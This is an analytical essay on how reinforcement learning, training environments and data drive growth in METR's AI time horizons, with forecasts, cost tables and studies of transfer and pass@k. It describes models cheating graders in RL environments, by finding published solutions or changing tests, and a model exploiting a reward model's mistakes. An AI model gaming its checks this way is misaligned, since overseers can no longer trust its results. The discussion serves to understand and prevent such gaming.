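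Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the connection more systematically in chess, where it was practical to vary both kinds of training. They pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in maths.

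If this holds at the frontier, the recent improvement in pretraining would also have had an indirect effect, because better base models would have made RL more productive just as RL compute was becoming harder to increase. In the catch-up example, k would rise as g fell, and the doubling time could stay constant for a while.

Shen and colleagues used the formula fitted to their chess results to find the best split of compute between pretraining and RL for models of different sizes. RL's best share rose with total compute, from about 20% for their 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. These models are far too small to show the right share for a frontier company, but the trend suggests that once a base model is good enough, compute for RL and pretraining should grow together.

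Some measurements show no plateau over a very wide range of compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and scored them with Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would win about four games out of five against the weaker one. Predictions from small experiments held for training runs with up to 100 times as much compute.

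The ordinary game score was much harder to predict than the Elo rating. Like METR's horizon, Elo uses the odds of success, so it has no ceiling, unlike a pass rate. Some apparent saturation in RL may therefore come from how researchers measure performance. But these agents learned from scratch, without pretraining on text, and Zheng and colleagues made them larger as compute increased, so the results are weak evidence about a language model of fixed size. Zheng and colleagues also argue against expecting such regular growth in every environment.

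Meta's report on Muse Spark is closer to frontier practice. The share of training problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, as did the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on new tasks also improved smoothly. The 16-attempt measure matters because RL can make a model choose its best strategy more often without enabling it to solve anything new. In the chess experiments, by contrast, more RL barely changed, or slightly lowered, the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts.

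Meta gave the number of RL steps but no figures for compute. If attempts got longer during training, later steps used more compute, and the gains would look smaller if plotted against compute instead of steps. The chart also covers only one model, so it can't show how returns change from one generation to the next.

### How the forecasts fared

RL budgets started small, which was at first a reason to expect faster progress. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compared the $1 million DeepSeek spent on RL with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pretraining, and predicted much better results as those companies raised their RL budgets. The same reasoning contributed to Ege Erdil's prediction that AI progress would accelerate in 2025. Measured doubling times did shorten, as predicted, but that doesn't prove RL was the cause.

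The second half of the prediction has been less accurate so far. Epoch AI thought growth in RL compute could slow within about a year, probably by 2026, and that progress in reasoning models might slow too. It also thought better data and methods might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected doubling times of about 170 days for the next two years. He thought a further slowdown was plausible because RL might bring diminishing returns without a better pretrained model. He also noted that the data fitted a one-time jump with o3, followed by growth closer to the historical rate.

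If time horizons had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's original estimate of two hours and 17 minutes, they would have reached just under five hours in February 2026 and would reach a working week in July 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week by November 2026, nearly eight months ahead of the forecast. Starting the forecast from GPT-5's higher horizon on TH1.1 narrows the gap to about four months.

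Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That would require task length to double every 96 days on average. The latest doubling time, from Kinniment and colleagues, is about 110 days, so growth has been closer to the pace of that 25% scenario than to the central forecast.

Ord's October 2025 forecast is harder to judge because it concerned the cost of RL, not time horizons. He may have been right that cheap tenfold increases were about to end. But he also suggested that AI companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to improve. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again a few months later, which counts against that suggestion.

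In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* gave a more specific date. Its author thought RL could keep growing at its current pace for probably not much more than another year. The author's best guess was that growth in time horizons would start to slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months, instead of every seven, would still leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

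Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1 in November 2025, which allows a rough check on that forecast. The table shows what the horizon would be after one year of growth from there.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 57 hours |
| 5 months | 28 hours |
| 7 months | 17 hours |
| 10.4 months | 12 hours |

A task length of 40 hours, or one working week, implies a doubling time of about four months or less. The simplest version of the catch-up argument assumes that RL alone determines the rate of progress and had caught up by the end of 2025. That implies a task length of about 12 hours, which looks clearly wrong. A mild slowdown during 2026 is still possible, because the estimates come from different task suites and the one for Opus 4.5 is imprecise.

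A slowdown may not have appeared partly because companies scaled up RL at different times. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic began large-scale RL later than OpenAI, Anthropic could still increase its RL compute quickly from a low base after OpenAI no longer could. The frontier would then stay on the faster trend until the last leading company caught up. Better pretraining and more efficient RL could also have made up for slower growth in RL compute. Companies haven't published RL's share of their training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

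The forecast that doubling times will fully return to seven months in 2027 is still unresolved. It depends on growth in RL compute slowing at every leading company, and on base models and training methods not improving enough to compensate.

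## How much does progress depend on training data made for the tested tasks?

More compute for RL helps only if a company has suitable tasks for its models to practise on. Practice on tasks like METR's probably accounts for much of the recent growth in time horizons, but AI companies publish too little about their training data to show how much. Practice tasks cost more to make as they get longer, but they are still a small part of AI companies' budgets, so their cost probably hasn't slowed progress so far.

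### Making an RL environment

An engineer at a company that wants to train a model to fix bugs might start with an open-source calendar program whose developers once fixed a bug that moved meetings by an hour when the clocks changed. The engineer copies the program's files from just before the fix into a container, a package that also holds the operating system and the tools the model can use.

The engineer then writes the task as a request to fix the bug, describing its symptoms but not its cause. Hidden tests grade the fix. Some tests fail on the original files and should pass once the bug is gone. For example, one test books a weekly meeting in March and checks its time in April. Other tests pass at the start and should still pass at the end, so a fix that breaks another part of the program gets no credit.

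The engineer must then prevent cheating. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment startups and AI companies for Epoch AI's FAQ on RL environments in early 2026. One interviewee warned that a model might search for a published solution, or look at later versions of the code if the engineer leaves them in the project's history. For the calendar task, the engineer would delete that history, limit internet access and keep the tests where the model can't change them. The first version of a grader rarely withstands cheating, and interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality.

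Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because RL compares several attempts at the same task and a model learns nothing when they all pass or all fail. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73% at a 2% pass rate and 6% at a 0.1% pass rate. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second person may try it without seeing the answer.

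Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, the company might replace the task with a harder one. Companies therefore have to keep finding new tasks as models improve.

### Prices, makers and spending

Barber and Denain give these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–$2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
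| Supplier's contract with an AI company | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights make a purchase four to five times as expensive. Reuse lowers the real cost, since one website replica can support hundreds of tasks and companies use replicas again for later models. OpenAI bought hundreds of replicas to train ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis. Companies also use records of earlier attempts in other stages of training.

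Specialist startups make many of the environments. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reported that one of them, Mechanize, was offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000 to build a small number of very realistic environments. Surge, a data-labelling company with $1.2 billion in annual revenue, had set up its own environments division. AI companies also build environments themselves, which avoids a supplier's profit margin and keeps their training plans secret.

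Estimates of total spending on RL environments differ widely. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected three- to fivefold growth into 2026. This estimate excludes Anthropic's own environment builders and other fields, but it suggests purchases were well below $1 billion.

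Even $1 billion would be small compared with the cost of compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, roughly double what it spent in 2025.

### Why the need for data could slow progress

One account of why time horizons grow exponentially makes them depend directly on data. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, treats a long task as a series of subtasks, any of which may be beyond the model. As in the earlier example of reasoning steps, halving the chance P that the model fails each subtask roughly doubles the number of subtasks, n, that it can complete with even odds. Sourbut's best guess is that P falls as the model sees more examples of similar subtasks, following a power law. If D is the amount of relevant data and α is a constant, then

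P ∝ D^(−α), and so n ∝ D^α

Nobody knows the value of α for RL tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year. That would take ten times as much relevant data if α were 1, and a hundred times as much if α were 0.5. If data grows more slowly than that, the doubling time lengthens. Sourbut expected this to happen quite soon after May 2026. The November estimate from Kinniment and colleagues shows no sign of it, though METR could barely measure the best models between May and November.

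Longer tasks also take more work to make. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argues that building tasks for long projects needs months of continuous attention, and that the unwritten knowledge of experts is now the bottleneck. If making a task takes three times as long as doing it (a factor chosen only for illustration) and experts cost $100 an hour, a task would cost $300 in expert time for each hour it takes to do.

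| Length of task | Cost per task | Tasks for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $300 | 3.3 million |
| 16 hours | $4,800 | 208,000 |
| 40 hours | $12,000 | 83,000 |
| 167 hours (one month) | $50,100 | 20,000 |

If horizons grow tenfold a year, a company must spend ten times as much each year to buy the same number of tasks at the limit of its models' ability. If it started with $1 billion for tasks and $19 billion for compute, and doubled its compute spending every year, it would be spending more on tasks than on compute within two years.

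The first limit may be managing experts and checking their work, rather than money. Founders told Barber and Denain that this was hard, while finding experts was fairly easy. One said it was what held back the company's revenue.

Cheaper tasks are a poor way out, according to Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. Writing for Mechanize, they estimated that an attempt at a task would soon take about 500,000 tokens, up from 100,000. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

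500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

per task. If a company uses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on compute. Saving money on a task by making it badly could then waste a much larger amount. Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The usual price about six months later was still $200 to $2,000.

The need for so much tailored data also led some people to doubt that general AI was close. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares the industry to the era of expert systems, programs that contained rules written by human specialists. Covering every human skill in this way would be slow and extremely expensive. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that it is pointless for companies to build skills into models beforehand if the models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't near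 if they won't.

The dilemma matters less for METR's trend than for general AI. Companies can afford to train models very thoroughly on software tasks because many customers will pay for that ability and the tasks are easy to grade. Horizons on these tasks could therefore keep growing quickly even if models never became good at learning on the job.

### How much of past progress came from data?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that people give too much credit to better training methods. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. The post attributes the gap mainly to more data and to data closer to the skills that benchmarks test. It offers no measurements, but suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which change matters more.

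*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study published on Patel's site, compared the effects of better data and better model design on pretraining. It combined seven model designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale tested, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, while the improvement in model design had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

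Newer data didn't always help. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, gave worse results than the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit. According to the study, this is probably because the benchmarks mostly used multiple-choice questions in ordinary web prose, so much of the Pile's variety was little use. Which data is better therefore depends partly on the test, and different data might have worked better on a coding benchmark.

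The experiment used at least ten million times less compute than the largest training runs, and it included no RL. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. Some design improvements also make very large training runs possible, and experiments on small models can't measure that benefit. The experiment makes it plausible that data plays a large role, but it doesn't estimate how much RL environments contributed to time horizons.

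### Can companies train for METR's suite?

A model might pass one of METR's tasks because it memorised the answer, was trained on similar tasks, or is good at solving unfamiliar problems. All three would raise its measured time horizon, but they mean different things for the trend.

Success from memorised answers would be little evidence of ability. In *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 critique, Witkin reports that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks that METR used in TH1. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without solutions. Memorisation would help models on some tasks but not others, which makes their progress hard to interpret.

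Some of METR's tasks are public. It keeps the rest private and uses outside providers of open models for them only if those providers keep no data. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped when METR removed the public tasks. Even if memorised answers caused the entire drop, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year earlier, had gained nothing from the public tasks, the doubling time between the two models would lengthen only from 3.2 to 4.0 months. Leaked answers on the public tasks therefore can't explain most of the growth.

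Practice on similar tasks is a more serious concern. In December 2025, the LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the frontier horizon had been between one and four hours all year, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. The HCAST paper publicly describes its tasks. Most in this range either involve machine learning or are cybersecurity contests in which players break into a system to find hidden text. A company could write similar tasks or buy them from a supplier. OpenAI had said it was working on both machine learning and cybersecurity skills for its Codex models. Customers also value these skills, so OpenAI may not have been trying to do well on METR's chart.

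A model's horizon could also be shorter if the company avoids training it on a subject the benchmark tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but none of those that took two to four hours. Only six tasks were in the longer range, and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had held back from training on cybersecurity because of its potential for misuse.

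Only 14 tasks fall in the range from one to four hours, so a little targeted practice could raise the measured horizon substantially. That range covers two doublings, with seven tasks per doubling. If the tasks are evenly spread and the slope of METR's curve stays fixed, the total number of passes determines the horizon. Each extra pass would then lengthen it by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%, and seven extra passes would double it. The exact effect would vary because METR gives related tasks less weight.

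shash42 also reproduced METR's trend from each model's overall success rate, without using results on individual tasks. Anything that raises the success rate, including practice on the topics METR tests, therefore raises the horizon in much the same way. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the particular curve that METR fits. That answers a statistical objection in the post, but not the one about practice.

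The new tasks in TH1.1 partly test whether companies trained narrowly for the old ones. If they had, their models' horizons should have fallen when these were added, but recent models' horizons rose. Growth also continued past four hours, so it can't have come from those 14 tasks alone. But METR had planned to take many of the extra tasks from the rest of HCAST, whose descriptions were already public, and the new tasks covered largely the same subjects as the old ones. The test is much better at detecting practice for particular tasks than general practice in software and cybersecurity.

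METR accepts that its tasks may overstate real-world ability. Avoiding this entirely would require tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments, which METR considers hard to achieve. Lewis objects more generally that every measure of AI capability tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. Training on the kinds of task in a benchmark can widen that gap, because scores rise faster than ability at everything else.

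Gains from training data made for the tested tasks are still real. A model that learns to fix bugs by practising on 10,000 of them can fix bugs. The trend is misleading only if people assume that other abilities have improved at the same rate.

METR's doubling time could also change if companies train on different tasks. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in training environments for office work, such as updating customer records and making spreadsheets. If companies moved effort from software to office work, the time horizons METR measures could grow more slowly while models became useful in more jobs. More effort on software would have the opposite effect.

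### Mass production

RL training on enough different tasks might eventually produce general skill. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predict this by analogy with pretraining. Before GPT-3, researchers usually trained a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues concede that skills learned through RL generalised poorly in 2025, but expect training across thousands of varied environments to change this.

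The amount of training data RL needs can be measured by how long people would take to do the tasks. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take one person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. RL on the scale of the largest pretraining runs would need about 1,000 times as much compute. If task time rises in proportion, that means about 6,000 years of work. One estimate is higher, at roughly 10,000 years, because the number of attempts per task could change.

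Ten thousand years of non-stop work is about 88 million hours. If making a task by hand takes three times as long as doing it, and labor costs $100 an hour, making enough tasks to fill those hours would cost about $26 billion. If a company could instead buy month-long tasks for $2,000 each, it would need about 525,000 of them, costing about $1 billion in total. So whether data becomes a serious obstacle depends heavily on whether longer tasks cost more to make.

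Barnett and colleagues propose keeping that cost down with what they call replication training. A model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The company making the task doesn't have to repeat the original developers' work, which may have taken months, but it does have to write thorough tests, which still takes a lot of engineering. Replication covers only software, so Barnett and colleagues doubt that it would teach models to manage projects in other fields.

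They offer a forecast, without results from models trained on different numbers of environments and tested on unfamiliar tasks. They also work for a company that sells environments. Two months later, the same three people predicted that companies would favour quality over quantity and move away from cheaply generated tasks. Both predictions can hold only if companies can make good replication tasks cheaply.

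Models have since become very good at this kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt looked at software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. He tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite; he had expected about four times. Models seemed especially good at writing replacements for existing software.

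That result would be expected if replication training works, but Greenblatt gives two reasons why easily checked tasks suit models. Companies can train models on them with RL, and a model can repeatedly test its work and correct its mistakes while it runs. His result doesn't show how much each contributed. He also found that models' judgment was improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks, especially in fields where RL is difficult. The uncertain part of Mechanize's forecast is therefore still how broad the resulting abilities will be.

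### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt disagreed with some people who expected progress to jump once companies replaced their poor early RL environments with good ones. He thought that better environments had already caused a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so more improvement of this kind would help continue the trend rather than push progress above it.

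The same argument applies to rising data costs, which some people expect to cause a slowdown. Companies have been paying for harder and better tasks throughout the period of fast growth, so the measured doubling times already reflect the difficulty of getting them. Greenblatt thought companies could reasonably spend a twentieth of their budgets on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. That would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or ten million at $100.

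This reply is strongest while environments cost little compared with everything else. Once they take up a large part of the budget, another tenfold increase becomes very expensive, as with RL compute, and data costs could start to slow progress. Greenblatt expects companies to learn to make better environments for the same money, which would delay that point.

### Environments built by models

Models could lower the cost of environments by helping to make them. They already do some of the grading, such as scoring work against a list of criteria. In 2025 Greenblatt expected their help to engineers to grow gradually, with no sudden jump when they became able to work alone. He guessed that a model would need an 80% horizon of at least 24 hours to build good new types of environment mostly by itself, and that reaching that point might take about three years.

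GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about 40 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours at the usual ratio between the two. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it may reach 24 hours sooner, around the middle of 2027.

But training environments are hard to check, unlike METR's tasks, which have clear tests of success. A flawed grader can reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. In 2026 Greenblatt was still unsure whether building environments counted as one of the easily checked tasks that models do very well, partly because it isn't clear how much harm many flawed environments would do. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many people were already using AI to build replicas of websites, but that the results were often too buggy to be useful. Companies also worry that the contractors they pay for expert knowledge will pass the work to a language model.

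Production would have to keep getting cheaper for a long time to offset the growth in task length. In the earlier example, cost rises in proportion to length. If models did 90% of the work at negligible cost, each task would cost a tenth as much. But if task length doubled every 3.6 months, a year of growth would cancel that saving.

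## How far do the trained skills carry over to other tasks?

Companies need fewer training environments when more of what a model learns in one is useful elsewhere. If practice at fixing bugs also made a model better at planning experiments or checking contracts, a modest number of environments could support progress in many fields.

Experiments on small models suggest that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, although long and varied training can add abilities. The gains transfer best to subjects that pretraining covered well. Frontier models still do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks a computer can check. But weak transfer would hardly affect METR's doubling time, because most of METR's tasks come from fields where companies train their models heavily.

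### Better odds or new abilities?

One way to find out whether RL teaches a model anything new is to let the model try each problem many times, before and after training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of 92%. In practice, researchers record n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate

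pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all failures.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to models of seven to 32 billion parameters, in maths, coding and problems with pictures. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the maths benchmark Minerva, with 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version.

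Over a single RL training run, too, the model's pass@1 on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 kept falling.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set before RL. After RL, it has a 50% chance on four-fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
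|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | over 99% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues found that after RL, there were more problems that a model solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it never solved. On the AIME maths competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models solved. In a set of school maths problems, the base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one correct line of reasoning. Luck is even less likely in coding, where a program has to pass every test, and the results there followed the same pattern.

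The base model gave high probabilities to the RL-trained model's solutions, similar to those it gave its own more typical answers. RL seems to have increased the frequency of certain lines of reasoning that the base model already produced.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect from RL. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 clearly beat its base model, however many attempts the two were given. The small model could learn approaches from R1 that it didn't find through RL.

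These results matter less for METR's trend than they might seem to, because a time horizon depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. Making an existing ability reliable therefore raises the horizon just as much as adding a new one. The models also had plenty of reliability left to gain. For all six RL methods that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If RL can only close that gap, its gains will eventually run out, but these models were far from that point.

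### Longer and more varied training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. In *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. RL methods often include a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. Liu and colleagues periodically replaced that copy with a newer one, so the model could keep moving away from where it began.

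Pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in maths and 55 points on logic puzzles. On some kinds of puzzle, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded every time. The trained model also solved some puzzles of a kind not in its training data.

The maths results were closer to those of Yue and colleagues. On some maths benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts stayed flat or fell. The largest gains came where the starting model was weakest, which may be why the two papers reached such different conclusions. Pretraining data contains a lot of maths, so a base model can already solve maths problems in many ways. The data contains far fewer unusual logic puzzles, which leaves more for RL to add.

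The starting model in *ProRL* had already been trained on R1's written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what RL can add to a plain base model. Some of the starting model's failures on puzzles may also have come from giving answers in the wrong format.

RL learns from successes, but it can teach a model to solve problems it never solves at first if the model can succeed at easier problems of the same kind. Suppose a model gets each step of a puzzle right 30% of the time. It solves a two-step puzzle 9% of the time, so 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. It solves an eight-step puzzle about once in 15,000 attempts, so RL on eight-step puzzles alone would teach it almost nothing. If practice on short puzzles raises its success rate per step to 80%, it will solve eight-step puzzles 17% of the time, and it can then learn from those as well.

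*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sides with Liu and colleagues, arguing that RL with a curriculum, which orders training problems from easy to hard, can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

The puzzle example also shows why the dispute is hard to settle for long tasks. The untrained model would have a 2% chance of solving a given eight-step puzzle even once in 256 attempts, so the ability would usually look new on a pass@256 test. Yet the model could already do each step some of the time. METR's longest tasks involve far more than eight steps, so making existing skills reliable can let a model routinely complete projects that were practically impossible for it before.

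There is little evidence from larger models. RL increased the number of problems that Meta's Muse Spark could solve when given 16 attempts at each, but it did not do so for Shen and colleagues' much smaller chess models. Sixteen attempts is also a weak test, because the starting models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained versions.

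### From one subject to another

Pass@k measures whether RL adds abilities in the subjects used in training. Measuring transfer requires training a model in one subject and testing it in others.

In a 2025 paper, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues tested whether maths training improves other skills. They began with more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. Most of those that did well in maths had gained little in other areas, such as science questions, coding and planning. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on maths alone. The copies trained with RL also improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

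Training on a narrow subject therefore doesn't have to produce a narrow model. RL avoided this narrowing better than the main alternative, training a model to copy someone else's answers. One likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own answers, which changes it less.

Another 2025 paper, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that transfer depends on the subject being tested. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 RL problems in six areas. Models improved in maths, coding and science even when the RL problems came from other areas. But they needed training on problems of the same kind to improve much in logic, simulation and questions about tables. The paper's explanation is that pretraining data contains a lot of maths, code and science but little of the other three.

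This fits the results in *ProRL*. RL in almost any subject can bring out the many skills a model has partly learned in pretraining, perhaps by teaching general habits such as checking an answer, but the model needs direct practice at skills that pretraining barely taught. Tailored environments would then be needed most for work that people seldom write about, including the routines of a particular company or laboratory.

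It would also make the recent gains in pretraining more valuable, since a better base model has more skills for RL to bring out. And it weakens Ord's comparison with DeepMind's Atari systems, where training on one game usually interfered with another. Those systems had no pretraining, so they had no shared knowledge for RL to draw on.

All of these experiments used small models and problems that a model can answer in a single response. None tested whether RL on week-long software projects makes a model better at other kinds of week-long projects.

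### How horizons differ between fields

In METR's July 2025 comparison of fields, which covers stronger models, horizons grew exponentially in most fields but from very different starting points. METR wrote in its January note that horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, and attributed the far shorter horizons for visual computer use to weaknesses such as poor perception. In the same note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The model's horizon on TH1 was 122 minutes, about 60 times as long.

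If the time horizons of two fields double at the same rate, the weaker field trails the stronger by a fixed delay. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than software's is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the weaker field would reach software's current horizon in 19 to 24 months, though software's horizon would have grown by the same factor by then.

The gap between two tasks' horizons grows if their doubling times differ. At its 20-month doubling time, Tesla's self-driving horizon would grow 2.3-fold in two years, while a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about 100-fold. But self-driving is poor evidence about transfer, because Tesla's software is a separate system that RL on a language model does not improve.

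Similar growth in many fields doesn't prove that skills transfer either. Companies may have trained their models in each field separately, and the demand for replicas of websites and office software suggests that they did so for computer use. A fairer test would use tasks that no company had reason to train for. WeirdML V2, which uses unusual machine learning problems, comes closer to that than most benchmarks, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it found elsewhere was concentrated in programming and maths, and might not extend to work that is harder to check.

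Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty within a single field. OpenAI built the benchmark SWE-Lancer from freelance software jobs with real prices. METR notes that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, even though more expensive jobs presumably take longer, and says it doesn't know why. A time horizon would mean very little for work like this.

### Tasks that call for judgment

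The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that METR's benchmark uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. In 2026 METR began to report more on how models handle tasks that lack these traits.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR judged the improvement roughly in line with the trend. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several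 weeks.

METR (2026) similarly called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its result on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest requires research ideas, but timing the training run shows whether they work. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

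The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks where people had to judge the quality of the models' work. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

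These two findings can both be true. A design may meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running, because it repeats an existing test or measures something nobody needs to know. Researchers need only a few good evaluations, so a model that reliably produces acceptable ones may save them little work.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar test, a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, where it was one of five tasks alongside the speedrun (METR, 2026). The skill is relevant to AI research because researchers also have to decide which arguments to trust before an experiment can settle the matter.

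A test like this has no answer key. If models are scored on how often they agree with human raters, a model with better judgment than the raters would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. This is a minor problem while models are clearly worse than people, but it will make the test less informative as they improve.

Models got better at designing evaluations during the year, but nobody can say how fast, because the grades aren't tied to lengths of human time and the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no fixed size. The grades therefore can't be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

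Training directly for this kind of judgment would be expensive. Suppose an expert earning $100 an hour needs half an hour to score one design. Scoring 64 attempts at one task would cost $3,200, nearly seven times the $480 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for the compute. A company could instead train a second model to predict the expert's scores, but the model being trained for judgment might then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Progress in judgment is therefore likely to depend more on transfer than progress in coding does.

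Greenblatt similarly found that models' judgment was improving more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. The evidence so far suggests that some of the gains carry over to judgment, but only after a delay, which nobody has measured.

### Learning one skill at a time

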